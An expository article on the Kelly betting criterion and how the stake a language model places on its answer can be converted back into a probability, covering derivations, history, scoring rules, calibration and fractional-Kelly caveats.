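# Reading an AI model's probabilities from the size of its bets

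## What does Kelly's theory say about how much to bet?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a favourable bet, given the probability of winning. John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), and card counters, sports bettors and some investors have used it since. It interests people who study AI models because it could be reversed to infer a probability from a stake, and a model's bets are easier to observe than its beliefs. Suppose a language model has 1,000 coins and can stake any number of them on its answer to a question. It wins as many coins as it staked if the answer is right and loses its stake if the answer is wrong. If the model stakes 200 coins, how likely does it think its answer is to be right?

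The model's bankroll is the money it has available to stake at that moment, here 1,000 coins. The stake fraction, f, is the stake divided by the bankroll, here 0.2. The bet is at even odds, meaning the bettor wins or loses exactly the amount it stakes. An agent's credence in a claim is its own degree of belief in that claim, expressed as a probability. If the chance of winning is p, each coin staked wins one coin with probability p and loses one coin with probability 1 - p, so the expected profit per coin, which gamblers call the edge, is p - (1 - p), or 2p - 1. The edge is 0.2 at p = 0.6 and zero at p = 0.5. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent. It need not rise in proportion to money, since a second thousand coins may matter less to someone than the first.

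Someone who asks what the 200 coins mean might want the model's credence, or a number that matches how often the model is right. The two are easy to confuse. The second goal is calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives claims a probability of 80%, 80% of them come true. An overconfident model might have a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right 60% of the time. A method that recovers the 0.9 correctly measures the model's belief, but anyone who relies on that number to judge the answers will be badly misled. Conversely, a researcher could collect thousands of bets, find that answers with a stake near 200 coins are right 75% of the time, and from then on read such a stake as 75%. That number would be well calibrated even if the model had no beliefs about its answers and its stakes merely happened to be higher on easy questions.

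### The stake that makes money grow fastest

A bettor who maximises expected money over a long series of favourable bets is likely to lose everything. With a positive edge, every extra coin staked adds expected profit, so this bettor stakes everything each time, and a single loss ends the game. Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, gives an example with a 2/3 chance of winning and one even-money bet a day for 20 days. Staking everything multiplies the bettor's expected fortune by 315, but it leaves the bettor with nothing 99.97% of the time, because the whole expectation comes from the one run of 20 straight wins. With a 0.6 chance of winning and ten bets, 1,000 coins become 1,024,000 about six times in a thousand and zero otherwise, for an average of 6,192 coins.

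Kelly looked instead at a gambler who stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll each time. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 - f. After n bets with W wins, the starting bankroll has grown by the factor

(1 + f)^W × (1 - f)^(n - W).

Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by n gives the growth rate per bet. Over a long run the share of wins, W/n, settles at p, so the growth rate settles at

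g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 - p) ln(1 - f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from a single bet. To find the best f, set the derivative to zero:

p/(1 + f) - (1 - p)/(1 - f) = 0.

Multiplying out gives p(1 - f) = (1 - p)(1 + f), and the terms in pf cancel to leave

f = 2p - 1.

The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the only maximum. At even odds, the Kelly stake equals the edge. When p is one half or less, the rule is to stake nothing. When p = 0.6, the rule is to stake 20%, which is what the model with 1,000 coins did.

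For p = 0.6, the table shows what happens to a bettor who starts with 1,000 coins and wins the expected 60 of 100 bets.

| Stake fraction | Growth per bet | Coins after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | 4,500 |
| 20% (Kelly) | +2.0% | 7,490 |
| 30% | +1.5% | 4,370 |
| 40% (twice Kelly) | -0.2% | 783 |
| 100% | ruin | 0 |

Betting twice the Kelly stake turns a favourable game into a slightly losing one. One win and one loss together multiply the bankroll by (1 + f)(1 - f), or 1 - f², so a bettor who stakes 20% loses 4% on the pair and one who stakes 40% loses 16%. Doubling the stake therefore doubles the gain from the edge but quadruples this loss. For small stakes, the growth rate is close to (2p - 1)f - f²/2, which peaks when f equals the edge and falls back to zero at double that. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*,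 calculated the exact stake at which growth reaches zero for a smaller edge. At p = 0.53, the Kelly stake is 6% and growth reaches zero at 11.97%. Any bettor who keeps staking more than that will almost surely see the bankroll fall towards zero.

A bettor who stakes 40% each time at p = 0.6 has an expected fortune of about 2.2 million coins after 100 bets, but the typical run ends with 783. A few very lucky runs raise the average.

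All this assumes a coin with a known and constant bias, but questions put to a model vary in difficulty, and the model isn't told its chance of being right. Ferguson proves that the rule still holds in such cases. To maximize the expected logarithm of final wealth, a bettor should stake a fraction 2p - 1 of the bankroll at each step, without considering later bets. Here p is the probability of winning that bet given everything the bettor knows so far. If the chance of winning is unknown, the bettor uses its average. In one of Ferguson's examples, the bettor starts out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, so the chance of winning the first bet is one half and the bettor stakes nothing. After one win, the probability rises to 2/3 and the stake to a third of the bankroll.

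So a Kelly bettor uses its credence as p when choosing a stake, but how its money grows at that stake depends on the real frequency of wins. If it has a credence of 0.7 in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will stake 40%, as in the fourth row of the table. It will slowly lose money in a game it could have profited from, although its stakes will still accurately reflect its credence.

### Where the rule came from

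Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy communication channel transmits information, and had used a theorem about coded messages to give that rate a meaning. Kelly wanted a meaning for it that didn't depend on coding. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games, with some errors, before the bookmakers hear them. He showed that the fastest rate at which the gambler's capital can grow equals the channel's rate of transmission. If the wire is right 60% of the time, that rate is about 0.029 bits per bet, which doubles the gambler's capital about every 34 bets.

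Daniel Bernoulli had used the logarithm in the eighteenth century to measure what money is worth to a person. Kelly used it because the logarithm of capital adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He insisted that this reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. His paper includes a case where the reason fails. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, his winnings don't compound, and he should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected return.

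Five years later, the statistician Leo Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that, in the long run, maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gets a bettor to a large target sum in the least expected time, and that a bettor whose strategy stays far from this strategy ends up infinitely worse off by comparison. Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who also stake fixed fractions. Edward Thorp, who worked out the theory of card counting in blackjack, heard about Kelly's paper from Shannon in 1960. As Thorp tells it, he used the rule at the tables and introduced it to other gamblers in his book *Beat the Dealer*. He also noticed that cautious players find the swings of full Kelly betting too large and usually stake less, which matters a good deal for anyone trying to infer beliefs from stakes.

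The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in work from the 1930s, had earlier tied degrees of belief to the odds at which a person is willing to bet, rather than to the size of the bet. Suppose a ticket pays 100 coins if the model's answer is right. If the model is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 60 coins, its credence is 0.6. In de Finetti's version, the agent names a price, and an opponent then decides whether the agent buys or sells, and how many tickets. An agent that names 70 when its credence is 0.6 may have to pay 70 coins for a ticket it values at 60.

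Kelly's gambler instead faces fixed odds and picks the amount. At even odds, the Ramsey and de Finetti approach shows only that a model that took the bet presumably thinks the answer is at least as likely right as wrong. Anything more precise has to come from the 200 coins it staked, and the size of a stake depends on how the bettor weighs gains against losses as well as on what it believes. Ramsey saw a similar problem with using odds. He thought money bets were an inexact measure of belief, partly because extra money is worth less to people who have more of it and partly because some people like or dislike betting itself. De Finetti avoided the first problem by keeping the stakes small, but someone using Kelly's formula can't do that, because the size of the stake is the evidence.

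### Samuelson's objection

Kelly admitted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against being rich. He then assumed a gambler who maximises growth. The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades on this point. In a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (reprinted 2011), he accepted that a growth maximiser will almost certainly end a long sequence of bets richer than someone who bets differently, but he denied that this makes the strategy best. For an investor whose utility is a power of wealth and not its logarithm, the growth-maximising strategy is not the best one, however long the sequence, and it never becomes even a good approximation. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson (1979) grants that the log bettor will beat him with odds that approach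 certainty, but says that he acts to meet his own tastes for risk.

One of Samuelson's examples shows that investors with the same beliefs can bet different amounts, which makes it hard to infer beliefs from bets. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) retells it from his correspondence with Samuelson. Three investors face a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, and all three think the two outcomes are equally likely. Dick, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, puts half his money in the stock. Harriet is more cautious and puts in two ninths of hers (22%), while Tom is bolder and puts in everything.

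Ziemba, who had taught and used Kelly betting for years, concedes that Samuelson's points are correct as theory, and adds a simulation that supports one of them. A bettor makes 700 bets at odds from even to 5 to 1, each with an edge of 14%, and stakes the full Kelly amount every time. In 1,000 repetitions, the bettor finished ahead 870 times and multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold 166 times. In the worst run, a starting sum of 1,000 fell to 18. Ziemba argues that the strategy is still extremely valuable to people who understand these risks, and that nobody sensible had claimed it was best for every utility function.

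Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, offered a sharper reply. Samuelson holds the investor's utility for final wealth fixed as the game gets longer. If one instead holds fixed the investor's utility for the growth rate achieved, Kelly's rule does become optimal in the long run. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) goes further and treats the logarithm as a fact about how wealth multiplies over time, rather than about the investor's taste. It objects to utility because anyone can choose a function that justifies reckless bets.

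These replies make a reasonable case for wanting growth, but they don't show that a given bettor wants it, which we would need to know to infer its beliefs from its bets. They also assume a long series of bets, which may not happen. Thorp points out that on a single even-odds bet, anyone who stakes more than the Kelly amount finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor with probability p, the chance of winning the bet. A model that answers one question and can't use its coins afterward has no long-run growth rate to maximize.

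Recent theory is closer to Paul Samuelson's view. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies investors over long horizons and finds that for most utility functions, very improbable runs of luck determine the best choice because they affect utility so much. It also finds that an investor with a constant attitude to proportional risks chooses a Kelly portfolio for distorted probabilities, which are more pessimistic than the real ones if the investor is more cautious than a Kelly bettor and more optimistic if the investor is bolder. Anyone who assumed such an investor was a Kelly bettor and inferred a probability from the bets would therefore get the distorted probability instead of the investor's credence.

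## How is a stake turned back into a probability?

At even odds, a Kelly bettor stakes f = 2p - 1. Adding one to both sides and halving gives

p = (1 + f)/2.

The result is the Kelly-implied probability, the probability at which the observed stake would be the full Kelly stake. For the model that staked 200 of its 1,000 coins, f is 0.2 and the implied probability is 60%.

| Stake out of 1,000 coins | Stake fraction | Kelly-implied probability |
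|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 200 | 20% | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 75% |
| 900 | 90% | 95% |

Each extra percentage point of stake adds half a percentage point of probability, so stakes from 0% to 100% of the bankroll cover only the probabilities from 50% to 100%. Even a stake of half the bankroll implies a probability of only 75%. If the model can also bet against its answer, the same formula converts that stake into the probability that the answer is wrong.

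### Other odds

Bookmakers and prediction markets rarely offer exactly even odds. Suppose a winning bet earns b coins of profit for each coin staked. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the Kelly stake as

f = (bp - (1 - p))/b.

The top line is the edge, and Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, notes that gamblers know the formula as "edge over odds". Solving for p gives

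p = (1 + bf)/(1 + b).

If a model stakes 50 of its 1,000 coins at 4 to 1, then b is 4, f is 0.05, and p is 1.2/5, or 24%. By the model's estimate, the claim is probably false, but betting on it is still worthwhile because a bet at 4 to 1 breaks even at 20%.

On a prediction market, the bettor buys contracts that pay one coin if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs m coins, the Kelly stake is (p - m)/(1 - m) of the bankroll, so

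p = m + f(1 - m).

A model that spends 100 of its 1,000 coins on contracts at 0.70 has an implied probability of 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 73%.

These formulas are all versions of one rule. As Beygelzimer and colleagues show, a win multiplies a Kelly bettor's bankroll by p/m, where m is the price, and a loss multiplies it by (1 - p)/(1 - m). So p equals the price times the factor by which a win would multiply the bankroll. At even odds, the price is 1/2 and the factor is 1 + f. At 4 to 1, the price is 0.20, and a win would have taken the model from 1,000 coins to 1,200, so p is 0.20 × 1.2, or 24% again.

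At even odds, a larger stake always implies a higher probability. When bets have different odds, it may not, because the stake depends on how far the bettor's probability exceeds the price. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, quotes the traditional advice that newcomers to horse racing should back the horse they think is undervalued, not the favourite. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.25 in a long shot that costs 0.10 and a credence of 0.82 in a favourite that costs 0.80. With 1,000 coins available for each bet, it should stake 167 coins on the long shot and 100 on the favourite. Anyone who compared only the stakes would wrongly conclude that the model had more confidence in the long shot.

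### Why the formula is exact for a Kelly bettor

Kelly described an equivalent way to bet that needs no conversion. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can divide the whole bankroll between the two sides, because coins on opposite sides cancel out, which has the same effect as holding money back. The best division gives each side a share equal to its probability, whatever the odds. In an even-odds example from Tammet, Järv and Draheim's *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a bettor with 100 coins and a credence of 0.8 puts 80 on the event and 20 against it, and ends up with 160 coins or 40. Staking 60 coins on the event and keeping 40 has the same result. An observer can read the 0.8 directly from the division but has to calculate it from the net stake of 60.

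Choosing a stake therefore amounts to reporting a probability. Let q be the Kelly-implied probability of whatever stake the bettor chooses, and let p be the bettor's credence. The stake is 2q - 1, so a win multiplies the bankroll by 2q and a loss multiplies it by 2(1 - q). The logarithm of the bankroll changes by

- ln(2q) = ln 2 + ln q after a win,
- ln(2(1 - q)) = ln 2 + ln(1 - q) after a loss.

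Apart from the constant ln 2, this is the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The rule is proper: a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting its real credence. If its credence is p and it reports q, its expected score is p ln q + (1 - p) ln(1 - q). The derivative with respect to q, p/q - (1 - p)/(1 - q), is zero only at q = p. A bettor maximising expected log wealth therefore does best with the one stake that implies its credence, and the formula recovers that credence exactly.

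The same holds at other prices. After a win, log wealth changes by ln(q/m), or ln q - ln m, which is the bettor's log score minus the score the market's price would earn. A Kelly bettor gains wealth when its forecast scores higher than the market's, and the price doesn't affect which report is best.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used this connection to train a language model. It treated the model's statements of confidence as a betting game, in which a stated confidence of q earned a reward of ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 - q) if it was wrong. This reward equals a Kelly bettor's change in log wealth at even odds, minus the constant ln 2. The logarithm is built into the reward here, whereas in an ordinary betting game, which pays in coins, it has to come from the bettor's own preferences.

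Without those preferences, the formula fails. An agent that only wants as many coins as possible on average stakes everything whenever it has an edge, so it bets all 1,000 coins whether its credence is 0.51 or 0.99. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of statistics notes, includes an exercise to prove the same result for absolute loss, the distance between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The forecaster does best by reporting 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. The even-odds bet is equivalent to this rule because the profit as a share of the bankroll equals 1 minus twice the absolute loss.

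In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe a general method that explains the difference. If a scoring rule is proper for an agent who cares only about expected money, passing its payments through the inverse of another agent's utility function makes it proper for that agent. For logarithmic utility, the inverse is the exponential, which turns the logarithmic rule's payment of ln(2q) into 2q, exactly what a Kelly bettor has after a win for each coin it started with. An even-odds bet is therefore the logarithmic rule converted into coins for an agent with logarithmic utility. An agent with a different utility function would need different payments. Liu and Saona note that someone who doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk can generally learn from fixed payments only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely.

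### Growth and calibration

The same identity connects the growth of a bankroll to the quality of the probabilities behind the bets. Each bet at even odds adds ln 2 to log wealth, plus the logarithm of the probability that the stake implied for what happened. Averaging over many bets gives

average log growth = ln 2 - log loss,

where log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability. Lower is better. Someone who gives every answer 50% has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, stakes nothing and ends where they began. A bettor's money grows only if its log loss is below 0.693.

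Suppose a model starts with 1,000 coins and makes ten bets at even odds. It stakes 20% of its bankroll on five of them and wins three. It stakes 60% on the other five and wins four.

| Number of bets | Stake | Result | Bankroll multiplied by | Implied probability of what happened | Log loss per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | Win | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 20% | Loss | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
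| 4 | 60% | Win | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 60% | Loss | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The losses total 5.867, so the log loss is 0.587 and the average growth is 0.693 - 0.587, or 0.106 per bet. Over ten bets, log wealth grows by 1.064, which multiplies the bankroll by 2.9. Multiplying out the fourth column gives the same result, 2,899 coins, and the order of the bets doesn't matter.

Over these ten bets, the model was perfectly calibrated. Bets whose stakes implied 60% won 60% of the time, and those whose stakes implied 80% won 80% of the time. If one of the four wins at the higher stake had been a loss, the bankroll would have ended at 725 coins instead of 2,899. The log loss would have been 0.725, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

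To see how much of such a result comes from poor calibration, group the bets by stake. In a group with implied probability q and a win rate of r, the average growth per bet is

[ln 2 + r ln r + (1 - r) ln(1 - r)] - [r ln(r/q) + (1 - r) ln((1 - r)/(1 - q))].

The first bracket is the growth a calibrated bettor would get from these questions, and it increases as the win rate moves away from one half. The second bracket, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the growth lost to miscalibration. It is zero when q equals r and positive otherwise. In the version with the extra loss, the 60% stakes won 60% of the time but implied a probability of 80%. Calibrated stakes would have produced growth of 0.020 per bet on those five questions, and miscalibration reduced that growth by 0.105. If the model had staked 20% on all ten questions, it would have finished with 1,223 coins.

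The reason the stakes were too large doesn't affect this calculation. A model with a credence of 0.8 that follows Kelly's rule stakes 60%, and so does a model with a credence of 0.6 that stakes three times the Kelly amount. If they bet on the same questions, they end up with the same bankroll and the same log loss, so an observer can't distinguish overconfidence from overbetting using the betting record alone.

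Underconfidence also reduces a bettor's winnings, but this is easier to miss because the bankroll may still grow. In one simulation by Tammet and colleagues, a bettor averages the probabilities reported by two sources with independent evidence. The average is too close to one half, because two independent pieces of evidence for the same claim should strengthen each other. The bettor's money grows, but by 0.089 bits per bet less than it would with the correct probabilities, where one bit is a doubling of the bankroll. After 100 bets, the bettor has 1/478 as much as someone who used the correct probabilities.

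At market prices, growth depends on how the bettor's log loss compares with the market's. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of decisions, starts from the theoretical result that expected log growth is positive when the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by the logarithmic score. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a forecaster beats the market on a different score and still loses money with Kelly stakes. Three outcomes have real chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster's probabilities are closer to the real ones by the sum of squared differences, but Kelly stakes lose 28% of the bankroll on average. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast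 is true. The forecaster's expected log score is -2.73, against -2.09 for the market, because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome.

A researcher who looked only at average winnings in coins could miss a model's overconfidence, because a few lucky runs can keep the average high while the typical bankroll shrinks.

### Zero stakes and rounded stakes

If a Kelly bettor can bet on either side at even odds and stakes nothing, its credence is exactly one half. If it can bet only on its own answer, as in the example with 1,000 coins, a stake of zero shows only that its credence is one half or less. A model that is sure its answer is wrong would stake nothing, as would one that thinks its answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

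When a bookmaker charges a margin, a zero stake is compatible with a range of probabilities, even if the bettor can bet on either side. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) considers a bookmaker who charges a for a contract on an event and b for a contract against it, where a + b exceeds one by an amount called the overround. Whelan puts the overround in competitive betting markets at around 4%. A Kelly bettor stakes nothing whenever its probability for the event lies between 1 - b and a, so if both contracts cost 0.52, a zero stake is compatible with any probability from 48% to 52%. A positive stake still implies an exact probability if the calculation uses the price actually paid. A 20% stake at 0.52 implies 61.6%, while treating the bet as an even-odds one would give 60%.

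Rounding also turns a single probability into a range. If the model can stake only multiples of 100 coins, a stake of 200 could stand for an ideal stake between about 150 and 250, so the implied probability lies between about 57.5% and 62.5%. At a market price of m, the error in the probability is 1 - m times the error in the stake fraction, or half of it at even odds. The same rounding therefore matters much less for a bet on a favourite than for a bet on a long shot.

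A model that reports its confidence on a coarse scale faces the same issue. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, under a suitable reward, the model's best choice is one of the two allowed values on either side of its true probability. A Kelly bettor with any doubt never stakes everything, because losing the whole bankroll has a log score of minus infinity. Near certainty, it should therefore round down even when the higher stake is closer to its ideal. If stakes must be multiples of 100 coins, a bettor with a credence of 0.99 should stake 900, although its ideal stake is 980. A stake of 900 covers everything from about 93% to just short of certainty, so reading it as 95% could badly understate how sure the model is. A model that rounded 980 up to 1,000 would appear to be certain.

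### What the formula assumes

The Kelly-implied probability equals the bettor's credence only under the following conditions.

1. The bettor has logarithmic utility. One that is more cautious or bolder would stake a different amount at the same credence.
2. The observer knows the bankroll that the bettor used. A stake of 200 coins implies 60% if the bettor had 1,000 coins in mind and 70% if it had 500.
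3. The bettor makes one bet at a time. Other open bets affect how much a win or a loss matters. In a market with three or more possible winners and no bookmaker's margin, Whelan shows that infinitely many combinations of stakes are equally good, so a single stake there has no unique meaning.
4. No limit on stakes gets in the way. If the maximum is 100 coins out of 1,000, a stake of 100 shows only that the credence is at least 55%.
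5. The bettor does the arithmetic correctly. A model with a credence of 0.7 might confuse the probability with the stake and bet 70% of its coins, which the formula would convert to 85%.
6. The bettor chooses the stake only for the money. A model might also bet more to sound sure of itself, or less because its instructions praise caution.

The implied probability doesn't show whether these conditions hold, because every stake from nothing to the whole bankroll converts to a valid probability. Offering the same bet at two prices provides a partial check. A Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.7 stakes 40% of its bankroll at a price of 0.50 and 25% at a price of 0.60, and both stakes convert back to 0.7. If a model's two stakes convert to clearly different probabilities, and its credence hasn't changed in between, at least one of the conditions has failed.

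## What if the bettor is more cautious or bolder than Kelly?

Gamblers who know Kelly's formula often stake only half of what it recommends, as Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes. This is fractional Kelly betting. The bettor works out the Kelly stake and then puts down a fixed share of it, and that share is the Kelly fraction, k. At even odds the stake is

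f = k(2p - 1),

so the credence behind an observed stake is

p = 1/2 + f/(2k).

A model that stakes 200 of its 1,000 coins has a credence of 0.60 if it bets full Kelly, 0.70 if it bets half Kelly and 0.90 if it bets quarter Kelly. At one-fifth Kelly (k = 0.2) it would have to be certain, and at twice Kelly its credence would be only 0.55. A single stake of 20% is therefore consistent with any credence above one half, because it determines only the product of k and the edge, which is 0.2.

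Bettors usually stake less than Kelly to avoid large swings. With a 0.6 chance of winning and stakes of 20%, three losses in a row take away almost half the bankroll. The forum post *never go full kelly* puts the wait for such a run at about 24 bets. For small edges, a half-Kelly bettor still keeps about three quarters of the growth rate, as the 10% stake did in the earlier table for p = 0.6.

### Caution looks like deference to the market

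A bettor might also stake less because it takes the market price seriously as evidence. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the resulting stakes are identical to those of a fractional Kelly bettor. If m is the market price, the fractional Kelly stake is k(p - m)/(1 - m). Adding m to the top line and subtracting it again gives

k(p - m)/(1 - m) = ([kp + (1 - k)m] - m)/(1 - m).

The right-hand side is the full Kelly stake for a bettor whose credence is kp + (1 - k)m, a weighted average of p and the price. At even odds, a half-Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.7 stakes 20%. A full-Kelly bettor who started at 0.7 and then moved halfway to the price of 0.5, ending at 0.6, also stakes 20%.

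Offering both bettors the same bet at a price of 0.6 doesn't separate them. The first stakes half of 25%, or 12.5%. The second now settles on a credence of 0.65 and also stakes 12.5%. Each bettor's stakes at the two prices convert to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65, so checking at two prices does show that something is wrong with the simple reading. If k and p are the same at both prices, we can also calculate them, because the implied probability rises by 1 - k for each unit that the price rises. Here k = 0.5 and p = 0.7. The first bettor's credence is 0.7, but the second held that opinion only before seeing the price. When the second bettor placed its bets, its credences were 0.60 and 0.65, the values Kelly's formula gives.

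Deferring to a market price can be sensible. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the weights a Bayesian meaning: if the bettor's opinion rests on t observations and it thinks the market's rests on t', then k should be t/(t + t'). They also mention an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But when a researcher offers even odds on every question, the price of 0.5 contains no information about any of them. A model that defers to it is making a mistake, so a small stake in such an experiment is better explained by caution or by a credence already close to one half.

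MacKay points out that fractional Kelly is equivalent to full Kelly with part of the bankroll held back as cash. A half-Kelly bettor with 1,000 coins bets exactly like a full-Kelly bettor who has the same bankroll but has put 500 coins aside. The fraction k can also change over time. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that bettors learn it from experience, raising it when they do better than the market and lowering it when they do worse. Such a bettor's stakes would drift over a series of bets even if its credences stayed the same.

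### Betting less because the probability is an estimate

Kelly's formula assumes that the bettor knows the chance of winning, which is rarely true. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) shows that a bettor with only an uncertain estimate should bet less than the formula prescribes. The reduced stakes did better than ordinary Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data.

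A bettor with imprecise estimates can do better by staking less than Kelly, because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. Suppose the real chance of winning an even-money bet is always 0.6, and a bettor estimates it at 0.5 half the time and at 0.7 the other half. When it estimates 0.5, it doesn't bet. When it estimates 0.7, it stakes 40% of its bankroll, twice the right amount, and the bankroll shrinks by about 0.2% per bet on average. If the bettor halves its stakes, it still doesn't bet half the time, but the rest of the time its bankroll grows at the full Kelly rate of about 2% per bet.

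Baker and McHale's rule of thumb for the best fraction is

k = d²/(d² + σ²),

where d is the gap between the chance of winning and the price, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimates. In this example both are 0.1, so k is one half. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reworked their calculation for a 0.7 chance of winning at even odds. The best fraction was about a half when σ was 0.2 and close to one when σ was 0.05.

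Morse wasn't sure this way of treating uncertainty was principled. Abram made the objection precise in the comments on *never go full kelly*, arguing, as in Ferguson's theorem, that a bettor with logarithmic utility who is unsure of the chance of winning should still stake the full Kelly amount for its average estimate of that chance, which is its credence. The post's author replied that he had assumed calibrated probabilities. Abram answered that full Kelly is the best long-run strategy for a calibrated bettor, however uncertain the bettor is.

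I think the example shows why Abram is right.

The questions the bettor put at 0.7 and those it put at 0.5 both win 60% of the time. Its estimates are right on average but not calibrated, because the high ones are high partly by accident. If the bettor knew this, it would put every question at 0.6 and stake 20%, with no further reduction.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that betting a fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate of the edge is the same as betting full Kelly on an estimate shrunk towards zero. It models the estimated edge as the real edge plus random error. If real edges have variance s² and the errors have variance t², the best fraction of Kelly is s²/(s² + t²), which is also the factor by which Bayes' rule shrinks the estimate. *Optimal Betting* (2025) reports a similar result by Rising and Wyner for investment portfolios. When the errors vary as much as the real edges, the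 best fraction is one half, and betting full Kelly on the raw estimate gives zero expected log growth.

If an agent shrinks its estimate before betting, working backward from its stake with Kelly's formula gives the shrunken number, which is its credence. This method gives the wrong credence when an agent keeps its forecast and reduces the stake in a separate step. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent that does this. One module produces a probability, in some configurations by calling an external language model, and another stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because the probability is only an estimate. If the forecast is 70% and the price is 0.50, the agent stakes 10% of its money, and working backward from that stake gives 55% instead of 70%.

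In that system, an observer who knows the rule can multiply by four. Other bettors don't scale their bets by one fixed fraction, so an observer can't reverse the scaling with a single multiplication. Metel tested several methods on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse, starting each with 500. Full Kelly ended with 1,038 on average and half Kelly with 743. The best method, which allowed for errors in its probabilities, ended with 1,244. It bet on about 250 races, compared with 493 for full Kelly, and staked more on each. *Modified Kelly Criteria* finds that the best reduction from the full Kelly stake also depends heavily on how the bettor measures the harm from a wrong stake, so two bettors with the same estimate and the same uncertainty could reasonably bet different amounts.

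### The argument that Kelly stakes are too small

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, another forum post, argues that Kelly's rule is too timid for anyone with a safety net or a career ahead of them. The rule uses the logarithm of wealth, which treats losing everything as infinitely bad, but a young doctor with no savings still has future earnings. In the post's example, an even-money game that the player wins three times in four, Kelly's rule is to stake half of current wealth. Counting future earnings as an extra 20% of wealth raises the best stake to 60% of current wealth. Once future earnings exceed current wealth, the player should bet everything they have now.

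An observer who knew only the player's current wealth would read the 60% stake as a credence of 80%, when it is 75%. One commenter replied that people should add their expected earnings to their wealth and then follow Kelly. On that view, the player has logarithmic utility, and the observer's mistake is leaving expected earnings out of the bankroll. The commenters also stressed that real bettors seldom know their edge this well, and the author agreed. This uncertainty is a good reason to bet less, but it doesn't help an observer interpret a large stake.

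*Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) argues that the Kelly rule itself can be too cautious. Its example is a bet that usually wins one coin per coin staked but occasionally loses 100. A Kelly bettor never stakes more than 1% of its bankroll on this bet, however unlikely the loss, because a larger stake could leave it with nothing. If the chance of the loss falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the stake rises only from 0.90% to 0.99%, so we would have to measure the stake very precisely to infer the probability. Ordinary even-odds bets don't have this problem, since the bettor can't lose more than it staked.

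### Reading stakes under other attitudes to risk

Fractional Kelly is a rule of thumb. To see what a stake means for a bettor with some other utility function, U, suppose the bettor has a bankroll of w and stakes a fraction f at even odds. At the best stake, the expected benefit of staking slightly more equals the expected cost:

p U'(w(1 + f)) = (1 - p) U'(w(1 - f)).

Here U' is marginal utility, the value of one more coin. Rearranging gives

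p/(1 - p) = U'(w(1 - f))/U'(w(1 + f)).

The left side is the bettor's odds on winning. The right side is how many times as much a coin is worth to the bettor after a loss as after a win. With logarithmic utility, a coin's value is one divided by wealth, so at a 20% stake the ratio is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.6, as before.

The results are simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), which is zero when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches one. The Kelly-implied probability, q = (1 + f)/2, has log-odds ln((1 + f)/(1 - f)).

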